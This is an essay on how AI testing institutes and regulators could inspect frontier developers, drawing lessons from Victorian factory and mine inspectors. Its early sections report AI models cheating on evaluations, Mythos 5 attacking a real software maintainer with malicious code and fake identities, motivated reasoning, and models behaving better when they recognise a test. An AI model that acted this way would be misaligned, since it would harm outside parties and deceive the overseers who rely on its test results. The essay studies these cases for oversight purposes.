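Stopping early makes rare misconduct easier to miss, which the formula does not take into account. If a model does something alarming in 1% of runs, 96 runs have a 62% chance of showing it at least once, while 35 runs have only a 30% chance. A team that also wants to catch rare misconduct should continue some tests after it has a good estimate of the model's ability.

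All these runs produce far more text than anyone can read. A UK AISI case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of printed pages long. At an average of 20 pages and two minutes a page, reading them all would take one person more than two and a half years. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a search for models that cheated, for instance by looking up an answer they were supposed to work out. Reviewing every transcript manually was infeasible, so CAISI's staff used Inspect to build AI reviewers. Cheating is common enough to distort results, and UK AISI found it in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

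Transect, which UK AISI released in autumn 2026, helps human testers follow what a model did, pick out the parts that need a closer look, and check interpretations against the original transcript. This check matters because an AI reviewer can misread a transcript or accept the tested model's excuse for what it did. Sorting tools are also weak at finding things nobody has told them to look for.

Outsiders can supply skills that the permanent staff lack. UK AISI has worked with the security firm Irregular and offered bounties for new tests, while CAISI draws on experts from other federal agencies. But an outside test can contain faults that its buyer does not notice. Anthropic found that the four break-ins it disclosed in 2026 all happened in tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected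 it to the internet. An inspectorate that buys tests needs someone who can check them for such errors before the first run.

### The inquiry into Mythos 5

UK AISI had a serious incident of its own in July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine running a hacking test, and they stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of the actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

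| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence. Each of the five models had about nine runs, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 39% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

UK AISI looked for causes of the episode in the set-up as well as in the model, much as air crash investigators would. Some runs had a faulty instruction that led the model to think the task had no legitimate solution, but the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. The testers had left internet access open, a choice they had judged acceptable for weaker models and not reconsidered soon enough. They had no purpose-built system for monitoring the runs in real time, and had never told the models to leave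 outsiders alone.

That left the question of whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. It had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this in October by recreating the moment just before the attack:

1. They took the summary of its own work that the model had been using as notes.
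2. They added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue in a simulation with no connection to the internet.
4. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

About four added facts were enough for most of the model's answers to describe an attack as harmful and out of bounds. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every simulated run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

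Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. An honest mistake is a poor explanation, since the model could give the right answer when asked. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. For example, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding tool that the maintainer must be an AI. Every invalid argument they found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, which is hard to explain as random error.

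Other models had the same fault to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models.

The inquiry has two weaknesses that an ordinary accident investigation would try to avoid. First, UK AISI was investigating a test it had designed and run itself. It dealt with this partly by sharing the transcripts with METR for independent review and with Anthropic, which published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Second, the investigators could not say why training had left such a gap between what the model said and what it did. They suggest that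 training had worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but checking this would require detailed training information held by the developer.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the best record in these experiments and never attacked. The investigators think it behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested, so the result may be less reassuring than it sounds. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

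In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and the measured rate of misconduct is

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model would misbehave in 20% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see misconduct in only 4% of runs. They can make the tests more realistic, but models are also getting better at recognising tests.

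Bad conduct in a test is still informative. A model that attacks after saying "this is only a simulation" could have been right only by luck, as Mythos 5's false claims about a real person show. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. An inspectorate that followed this rule would raise some false alarms, but excusing every such case would mean relying on the model's own statement about the point in dispute.

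### Keeping the tests themselves safe

After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen, and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The paper describes the changes as a first phase, with more still to do. The National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body, helped.

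These controls may make a model look weaker than it is, because it is tested without the internet access that real attackers have. Allowing access only to a list of approved sites is a reasonable compromise, though someone has to maintain the list and a model may use a listed site in an unexpected way.

A sealed environment can also leak information in smaller ways. In April the institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed-off system for running untrusted software. Despite the initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this can also work out that it is being tested, so better security should make tests both safer and harder to recognise.

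Testers hold some of the most dangerous versions of these models, with the safeguards off. A developer's good security does little if a spy can get the same model from a poorly protected tester. An inspectorate that cannot protect such a model should test it on the developer's premises or leave the test to a better-equipped partner.

### What happens before the test

Even a perfect pre-deployment test may come too late, because developers first use new models internally, often with wide access to company systems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The long, networked tasks that concerned the company were hard to test in a short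 time. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said in October that risks were now emerging during development.

A visiting team would struggle to see any of this. One alternative is to station inspectors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It normally has at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's fifty or so sites. They have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without an escort. They check the control room and its logs, watch repairs and safety tests, follow up the operator's own reports of faults, and are the first officials on hand in an emergency. The commission's long-standing practice has been to move them to another plant within seven years. Specialist teams from its regional offices still visit to examine subjects such as fire protection.

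Resident inspectors can miss visible problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant.

At an AI developer, residents would see different things from a model tester:

| Question | Pre-deployment test | Resident inspectors |
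|---|---|---|
| What can the finished model do? | Measures it directly | Would see mainly the developer's own results |
| How does the model behave in the company's own work? | Can only simulate it | Could read logs of real use |
| Did the developer change the model or its safeguards after the test? | Cannot tell without a new test | Could follow the changes |
| How quickly do staff respond to an alarm? | Does not cover it | Could compare the alarm with the response |
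| Did managers overrule a safety objection? | Does not cover it | Could attend the meeting or ask those who did |

OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. A resident inspector with access to the incident log could have asked about the activity then, but might not have recognised its importance.

Much of a resident inspector's advantage at a nuclear plant comes from walking around and knowing where to look for problems such as a leak or a missing guard. At an AI developer, almost everything that matters is on a computer, so being in the building would be of little use without direct access to training records, internal test results and monitoring alerts. With that access, a resident could do some of the work remotely, but would miss the conversations in which an engineer mentions that something looks odd.

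Staffing is the main obstacle for a small body. Two resident inspectors at each of five developers would take ten people, more than a third of the 28 whom CAISI's budget could support, and all ten would need to be skilled enough to understand the developer's newest research. Fewer staff would be needed if a pair of inspectors visited each developer for one week a month and had continuous access to its records. That would take ten person-weeks a month, or between two and three full-time staff. The inspectors would miss some meetings, but they would know the people and systems well enough to ask for the right records when the next model arrives for testing.

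## What to do when an inspection finds a breach

An inspector who finds an unfenced machine, or a training run that nobody is monitoring, has to decide how hard to press the firm. The inspector can, in increasing order of severity, advise the firm informally, warn it in writing, order it to fix the breach by a certain date, fine it, prosecute it or close the site. The more severe measures tend to take more of the inspectorate's time, because a firm with more to lose fights harder and a court expects better evidence.

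### Starting low

The best-known account of how to use such a ladder, *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that an inspector should normally begin with persuasion, move up only if the firm does not respond, and ease off once it does. Many firms obey the law out of duty or concern for their reputation, and early threats can make them less cooperative. Others cooperate because they expect to be penalised if they refuse, so persuasion works only if the firm believes that penalties will follow. The book also warns against relying on a single drastic penalty, such as closure, with no milder ones, because large employers know that a government will rarely close them over a modest breach.

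A credible threat of prosecution saves a small staff a great deal of time. Suppose inspectors find 100 breaches a year, and advice takes half a day per case, an order with a return visit takes two days, and a prosecution takes 20 days. The table compares a district where firms believe the threat with one where they doubt it. All the figures are invented.

| | Firms expect prosecution | Firms doubt it |
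|---|---|---|
| Breaches settled by advice | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Breaches settled by an order | 15 of the other 20 | 30 of the other 60 |
| Cases left to prosecute | 5 | 30 |
| Staff days needed | 190 | 770 |

Prosecuting all 100 firms at once would take 2,000 days. One inspector could handle everything in the first district in a working year, but the second district needs three or four inspectors. If it has only one, that inspector will have to drop most of the prosecutions, and the firms' doubts will prove justified.

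The method assumes that the inspector and the firm will meet again. An American employer who can expect a visit once a century has little reason to worry about what the inspector might do next time. A small inspectorate can partly solve this by checking that firms comply with every order it issues, even if that leaves fewer days for new sites. The method suits AI better, because officials deal with the same few developers several times a year.

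### Horner and the magistrates

Horner worked in much this way in the Lancashire mills. Martin describes an informal principle of minimal prosecution. When a mill lacked age certificates or had not posted the required notices, Horner used his personal influence and made the owner promise to do better. These offences were trivial or hard to prove. He was more willing to prosecute over working hours. In his report of January 1839, which The Peel Web reproduces, he wrote that most mills fairly observed the main provisions, but that he had been forced to prosecute in many other cases.

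Horner also chose at least one target for its prominence. In June 1837 he took Ashworth's of Bolton to court for numerous breaches, including employing children without certificates. The firm had a reputation for treating its workers well, and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same statistical society as Horner. Cawood thinks Horner wanted to show that nobody in his own circle was exempt. Ashworth had already written the year before that "even the most respectable do not escape".

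The owners sat alongside the four magistrates during the hearing. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three others, imposing the minimum fine of 60 shillings, plus 51 shillings in costs. As Cawood points out, it was cheaper to pay and go on employing the children. Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840, this time with a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that the offence had occurred but decided that the firm had not been wilfully or grossly negligent, and fined the child's father 20 shillings instead.

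In 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. Each conviction had cost Ashworth's 37 shillings in 1837. At those rates, a prosecution cost an owner about five shillings on average. The figure is rough because it combines cases from different years, but no plausible correction would make it large enough to deter owners.

The mines inspectors did no better in court. Mackworth, the inspector whose district included South Wales, lost most of his cases against coal owners. After an explosion killed 114 men and boys at Cymmer colliery in 1856, a jury acquitted the manager and four other officials of manslaughter.

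Bias among the magistrates is harder to prove than these cases suggest. Godfrey (1999), in *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour*, found that 80% of the magistrates at Bradford and neighbouring East Morley were mill owners, although manufacturers made up only an eighth of those eligible to sit on the wider West Riding bench. Yorkshire employers also ran a private inspectorate, which prosecuted workers for taking wool home. It won 82% of its cases between 1844 and 1876, compared with a 64% conviction rate for simple theft at Bradford in the late 1860s. But the employers' inspectors often caught workers carrying the wool, which made those cases easy to prove. These inspectors also complained that magistrates obstructed them. Godfrey notes that historians have studied the Factory Act cases at length without agreeing on whether the courts judged them fairly.

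A Commons committee recommended in the early 1840s that mill owners should not hear such cases. That is still the right remedy, because an inspectorate cannot wait to find out whether a particular bench is biased.

Inspectors' results in court eventually improved. According to Hansard, magistrates dismissed only 75 of 3,220 factory cases in 1894, or about 2%. Clearer law probably helped, but inspectors may also have avoided cases they might lose. They had also learned to bargain. A return in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* lists a case from September 1862 against Mary Jones, who had employed three young people after 6 p.m. near Bridgend. She paid a £1 fine and £1 in costs. The inspector withdrew two of the three charges once she had paid the costs, so he got a conviction without having to prove all three.

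### Why inspectors prosecuted so little

Scholars disagree about whether this restraint was sensible or a failure to enforce the law. The sociologist W. G. Carson held that it made factory crime "conventional": officials and the public came to see breaches as an ordinary part of business rather than as real crimes. On this view, the state could not be seen to treat its most powerful class as criminals, so it had inspectors negotiate instead. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied that Carson was wrong to measure enforcement by counting prosecutions. They argued that a handful of inspectors with thousands of sites could get more compliance by spending a day on persuasion than by spending it in court.

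Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*, tested both views against the experience of Ontario, which appointed three factory inspectors in 1887. In the first 12 years of enforcement, they prosecuted 35 charges, roughly one per inspector per year. Four were against parents. Nearly all the others concerned women's and children's work or bakery hours, and only two concerned general health and safety. Yet the law allowed a fine of up to $500, or a year in prison, for keeping an unsafe factory.

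Late in 1887 a royal commission questioned one of the three, James Brown, a former trade union activist. A member asked whether he had instructions to persuade rather than prosecute. The chairman interrupted to suggest that the question was improper, and Brown never answered it.

Tucker accepts that Ontario gave its inspectors far too few resources, but does not think this fully explains their conduct. The inspectors also believed that careless workers caused most accidents and that employers generally took their responsibilities seriously. His more serious criticism is that they took normal industrial practice as their standard, even where it was plainly dangerous. An inspector who persuades nine in ten owners to follow common practice will have an excellent compliance record, but the machines will be as dangerous as before.

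Bartrip and Fenn seem to be right about the bottom of the ladder. The invented figures above illustrate how much time persuasion can save, and Martin adds that Horner would probably have prosecuted more if the law had had fewer loopholes. But a shortage of time does not explain why Ontario's inspectors brought only two general safety cases in 12 years. They could have brought a few more, which might have made their advice more persuasive. Carson's explanation, or Tucker's version of it, fits Ontario's record better.

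The two sides could settle more of their argument if inspectors had recorded what they asked each firm to do and whether the firm did it. A modern inspectorate should keep that record for every breach, so that it can see whether its inspectors are persuading firms to make difficult changes or only cheap ones.

### How one fine reaches other firms

Horner could not know whether prosecuting Ashworth's had led other mill owners to change their ways. Two American studies have measured this kind of effect, and both found it large.

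Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their own discharges every month to 23 state and federal authorities, so the researchers could see breaches even without an inspection. They found that one additional fine cut the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, with other mills responding almost as strongly as the one fined.

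Suppose a state has ten mills and each exceeds its limits in 2% of months, close to the average in the study. Together they commit 2.4 violations a year, and fining one mill prevents about 1.6 of them. Only 0.16 of the prevented violations would have occurred at the fined mill, so an inspectorate that judged the fine by looking only at that mill would miss nine-tenths of its effect.

Shimshack and Ward explain this by the regulator's reputation. Mill managers do not know how strict their regulator is, and they learn from seeing a neighbour fined. Formal orders and notices of noncompliance had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine. These findings weaken the case for relying on the lower steps of the ladder. Warnings may well be useless when the regulator never fines anyone, but the findings do not show that they are useless in general.

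A fine may not produce a two-thirds cut everywhere. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined any mill for these breaches during the nine years, so a fine was unusual enough to be noticed. A regulator that already fines firms every week would probably gain less from one more. The figures also rely on the mills' own reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present and found no sign of it, but this check would miss a mill that usually under-reported and could cut its discharges quickly for a visit.

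Publicity can spread news of a penalty further than word of mouth within the trade. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties reached $40,000, without announcing the new policy. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Johnson therefore compared what later inspections found at other workplaces in the same industry and area as employers just above and just below the cutoff.

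Workplaces near a publicised offender had fewer violations and fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 more OSHA inspections would have. Those inspections would have cost over $700,000, at the $3,400 each that Johnson and two colleagues estimated in their study of OSHA's targeting. Johnson (2022), in a talk also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, added that the effect extended up to 50 kilometres. Within that distance, other workplaces improved about three-quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

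The effect was larger where local newspapers were strong, and much larger where more workers belonged to unions. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of a costly response from their own workers. In a summary of the research, the American Economic Association points out that press releases may therefore do less in places without newspapers or unions. Johnson suggests in the same summary that social media might fill some of the gap, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

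These press releases announced large penalties, so the study does not show that publicity works without a penalty. Johnson's finding is compatible with the failure of formal notices in the paper industry, because those notices imposed no fine and few outsiders would have seen them. Publicity can also do lasting harm to a firm that later wins its appeal. An inspectorate that announces a penalty should mention any appeal and publicize the outcome as prominently as the penalty.

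A fine on an AI developer can influence only a handful of other firms, so no press release in this industry will have the effect of 210 inspections. But almost all of those firms will hear about the fine within a day. Their engineers are also hard to replace and can easily find other jobs, which may give them some of the influence that unions gave the workers in Johnson's study.

### The EU's first cases

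The EU AI Office has a nearly full range of escalating enforcement options, from informal dialogue to the recall of a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer can also be fined for ignoring a request for information, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model. The power to impose these fines may be the most useful one a small office has, because proving that a developer neglected a systemic risk is slow, while officials can prove that it missed a deadline by checking the date.

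Developers may not believe that the Commission will use the upper steps. Before the powers took effect in August 2026, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them, arguing that the whole system's credibility depended on it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

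A large fine would also have political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A developer might reasonably conclude that the Commission would hesitate to impose the maximum. Smaller fines for late or false answers would be easier to defend, and judging by the paper mills, other firms would probably notice them.

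The Commission now appears to be escalating its enforcement. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during testing.

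The cases could fail on a point of law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If a court agreed, developers would learn that the Commission cannot punish what happens before a model goes on sale, much as Lancashire's mill owners learned what their magistrates would excuse. The Commission should then quickly ask for an amendment, as Horner did with the Factory Acts.

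If the cases succeed, the Commission should fine the two companies less for what they disclosed promptly than for anything they left out, and say so publicly, so that other developers still have a reason to report.

### When the inspectorate cannot punish anyone

UK AISI and CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything, so their options, from mildest to strongest, are to advise the developer privately, publish their findings, or refer the case to someone with more power.

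Private advice is quick and keeps relations friendly. It works when the developer wants to fix the problem, as developers usually do when testers find a way around a model's safeguards before launch. It is much weaker when the fix would delay a release or, as the first coal mine inspectors found, cost a lot of money.

Publication lets customers, employees and legislators put pressure on the developer. An institute can publish a finding without showing attackers how to exploit the weakness, by stating what kind of weakness it found, when it told the developer and whether the developer has fixed it. The developer may offer less access next time, and an institute that depends on goodwill will feel this risk most when its findings are most serious.

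An inspectorate can refer a breach to a body that has powers it lacks. Testers who find that a model can exploit a flaw in widely used software can tell the software's maker and the national cybersecurity agency. They can give evidence of a crime to the police, and a government department that buys the model can stop using it. The EU AI Office could open a case based on another institute's findings, although the institute might then lose some of its access.

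The institute and the developer would do best to agree on how to handle findings before the first test. An access agreement could give the developer 30 days to respond to a finding before the institute may publish a summary, and could list the dangers that the institute will report to others immediately. Staff would then not have to decide in each case whether to offend a company whose next model they want to see. If a developer refused to sign, the institute could settle for a shorter list, covering only urgent dangers and false statements about the institute's tests, which the developer would find embarrassing to oppose.

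### Four common cases

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of breach. If a breach fits two rows, the inspector should use the lower one.

| Breach | Inspectorate with legal powers | Body without them |
|---|---|---|
| First and minor | Advise the firm, agree a date for the repair and check that it happens | Tell the firm privately and ask for proof of the repair |
| Repeated | Issue an order, then impose a fine larger than the firm's saving and publicise it | Publish the finding and the firm's failure to act |
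| Concealed | Go straight to a fine or prosecution, and recheck the firm's earlier reports | Refer the evidence to a regulator or prosecutor, and publish once the firm has had a chance to reply |
| Imminent danger | Stop the work first and investigate afterwards | Contact the firm, and anyone who can stop the work, the same day |

A breach counts as repeated if it has the same cause as the last one, even if it looks different. A developer that leaves one test environment connected to the internet in March and another in June has probably not fixed the process that sets them up. The inspector should also find out whether the firm is unwilling to comply or does not know how. A small firm that has tried to comply and failed may need an engineer's advice more than a fine.

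When a firm has concealed a breach, inspectors are justified in skipping the lower enforcement steps. Those steps rely on persuasion, which works only if inspectors can believe the firm, and a firm that lied about the breach may also lie about the repair. But inspectors first need proof that someone at the firm knew the truth, because at an AI developer the model itself may have produced the false record. If they are unsure whether anyone knew, they can begin by ordering the firm to preserve and hand over the original logs. An honest firm can do this easily, and refusing is a breach that even a small inspectorate can prove.

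## How to keep inspectors independent

An inspector who lets a breach pass may be saving time for something worse, or may have stopped wanting to find breaches at all. Capture is the state of an inspectorate that serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. It does not require bribery, and it can come about in four ways:

- Inspectors hope for a job at a firm later, so they avoid annoying it now.
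- They share the industry's outlook, often because they trained in it, and accept dangers that an outsider would question.
- They depend on the firm for information or access, and fear that a harsh report will cost them the next visit.
- Ministers put pressure on them, sometimes because firms have put pressure on ministers.

A remedy for one threat to inspectors' independence may do nothing about another. For instance, a ban on taking industry jobs will not change the mind of an inspector who honestly believes the industry is safe.

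### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for the pessimistic view in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Firms want the state to keep out competitors or hold up prices, and they can offer politicians votes and money in return. A rule that moves £10 million from ten million customers to ten firms costs each customer £1 and gives each firm £1 million. The firms will hire lobbyists to get such a rule, and most customers will never hear of it.

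Howard Marvel applied this reasoning to the 1833 Factory Act in *Factory Regulation* (1977). He argued that the Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered rivals, which made up for time lost in droughts by working long hours when the rivers were full. So some owners may have had reason to want the law enforced. But most were hostile or ambivalent, and a law that suits some firms can still be enforced honestly.

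Used loosely, Stigler's theory can explain almost anything, because lenient inspection can be read as serving the industry and strict inspection as serving the large firms that can afford to comply. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and helped to cause it. Without this evidence, the inspectors may have been short of staff or mistaken. The evidence is hard to find when firms lobby in private, so its absence does not prove that an inspectorate is independent.

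### Two factory inspectors

Horner dined with mill owners but still prosecuted them. James Stuart, who inspected Scottish mills, was much laxer, though both men were Scottish Whigs who got their posts through patronage.

In 1848 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, advised the inspectors not to prosecute owners for working young people in relays unless there was reason to think the young people had worked beyond the legal hours. Karl Marx relates in *Capital* (1867) that Stuart then allowed relays throughout Scotland. The English inspectors replied that a minister had no power to suspend the law, and went on prosecuting. Marx was not a neutral witness, since he admired Horner and praised his "moral courage", as Cawood notes. Stuart could say that he was following official advice, so the episode is better evidence of pressure from a minister than of capture by mill owners.

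Horner's private income let him be stubborn, but Martin writes that he also believed strongly in independence of mind. Horner once wrote that scientists and politicians alike should be as ready to admit a fact that contradicts their opinions as one that supports them. An inspectorate cannot count on finding many people like him, so it needs safeguards that work for ordinary officials.

### Mines inspectors and coal owners

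From 1855 a mines inspector had to have seven years' experience of managing mines, so every new inspector had once done the job of the managers he inspected, and miners noticed this. In 1877, after an explosion at Blantyre in Scotland killed at least 207 miners, the MP and former miner Alexander Macdonald said that nobody could protect human life by "dancing in the halls of the rich". He also alleged that miners who wrote to an inspector about dangers soon lost their jobs, because their names reached the management.

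*Dancing in the halls of the rich* (Singleton and Reveley, 2023) describes how often inspectors and mine owners met. Committees of owners drafted each district's special safety rules together with the inspector. After one heated negotiation in the early 1860s, the inspector received a gold snuff box. Inspectors also belonged to the mining institutes, where they discussed engineering with owners and managers on more or less equal terms. Workmen and union officials could not join. The Home Office told inspectors not to aggravate owners with prosecutions, and an inspector needed its permission to prosecute an owner or manager.

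Historians disagree about how independent Victorian mine inspectors were. Ben Harvey, who studied the Oaks colliery disaster of 1866, suggests that inspectors colluded with managers or at least shared their culture. Bartrip and others describe conscientious, overworked officials whom neither side trusted. Singleton and Reveley tested the charge of bias by reading the inspectors' annual reports for every even year from 1870 to 1900. Each researcher separately recorded whom the inspector blamed for each fatal explosion, and the two then resolved any differences between their records.

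| Type of explosion | Management wholly or partly blamed, all cases | Same, leaving out unclear cases and those where nobody was blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas or coal dust | 33% | 51% |
| Gas or coal dust, ten or more deaths | 68% | 84% |
| Blasting | 4% | 7% |

Inspectors were willing to criticise managers publicly after a disaster, but were much more lenient after blasting accidents, which typically killed one man. They usually blamed the miner's carelessness and ignored long hours and unstable explosives. Singleton and Reveley accept that this was a bias towards employers, though a limited one.

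The results are also consistent with inspectors protecting their own reputations. Newspapers and Parliament followed the large disasters closely, so an inspector who excused the owner would have risked his reputation, while few people outside the pit would have questioned his account of a single death. Inspectors may have been franker among themselves. In 1910 Hugh Johnstone surveyed colleagues in the west Midlands, who attributed under 2% of accidents to neglect or rule-breaking by mine officials and 44% to workmen's rule-breaking or lack of caution. They thought most of the rest were unpreventable. The survey covered all kinds of accidents, so it does not directly contradict the reports on explosions, but these inspectors evidently saw little fault in management.

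A shared outlook can also stop inspectors from learning. In 1876 William Galloway, an assistant inspector, published experiments suggesting that coal dust could spread an explosion through a mine with very little gas. Most mining engineers disagreed, and Galloway had to leave the inspectorate. In 1888, dust amplified an explosion that killed 30 men at St Helen's colliery in Cumberland. The inspector there partly excused the mine's officials because they, like many others, had not understood the danger of dust. A royal commission accepted in 1894 that coal dust could explode. This can happen without bribes or threats if the inspectorate recruits from one profession and treats that profession's opinion as the standard.

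### What happens when firms hire inspectors

Modern research has concentrated on the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, who each decide on many similar applications. Examiners granted over a tenth more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when those firms were recruiting, which honest respect for a firm's work would not explain. The patents also attracted fewer citations, which suggests they were of lower quality.

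Research on banks suggests the opposite. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if they earned their future jobs by being lenient. The researchers think banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules. If so, an ambitious supervisor has a reason to favour complicated rules, but not to overlook breaches of them.

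*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and the same three economists, compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same banks on a fixed timetable. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states' leniency was associated with more bank failures. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, which a tough rating might have hurt. The researchers found no support for the theory that they were protecting their own careers.

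For *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite surveyed Australian nursing-home inspectors about their attitudes. They separated three attitudes that are often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with a particular home's problems, and being reluctant to get tough. An inspector could show one without the others, and a background in the industry was only weakly related to them. Makkai and Braithwaite therefore doubted that stopping people from moving between the industry and the inspectorate would do much good. But they measured attitudes, not behaviour, and an inspector who favours toughness on a questionnaire may still hesitate when facing an angry manager.

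The patent results are more worrying for AI, because an AI tester who decides that an odd transcript is not worth reporting is in much the same position as a patent examiner. Few people check an examiner's judgements, and an undeserved patent seldom causes a scandal, whereas a bank supervisor's mistake may end in a very public failure.

### Close ties between testers and developers

Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some of UK AISI's leaders also used to work for frontier developers. AI testers who leave for industry have the same few companies to choose from, so they will probably join one whose models they have tested. A factory inspector who joined the industry could choose among thousands of mills, most of which he had never visited.

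Testers and developers also do research together. UK AISI and Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to expand their joint work on safety. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic offers American government testers early access to models, help from its staff during tests and a "significant compute allocation". These offers would improve the tests but could become hard to give up. If a developer provided computing power worth $2 million a year, replacing it would cost CAISI a fifth of its budget, and CAISI would also risk losing access to the models.

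No public evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture in either institute. UK AISI published its findings about the attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in damaging detail. Transformer reports that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI released with their new models in mid-2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is encouraging, but as with the evidence from the mines, outsiders can see only how the institute behaves after a serious incident, not how it treats the small, doubtful findings it could easily leave out of a report.

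### CAISI and the White House

CAISI's independence has come under more visible pressure from its own government than from developers. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director.

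In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do, according to several people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Hsiao, 2026). A week earlier, an executive order had assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to test models' hacking skills in secret. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) then asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its reports helped researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It may not have stopped entirely, since CAISI and UK AISI had reached a joint finding on a Chinese model in July.

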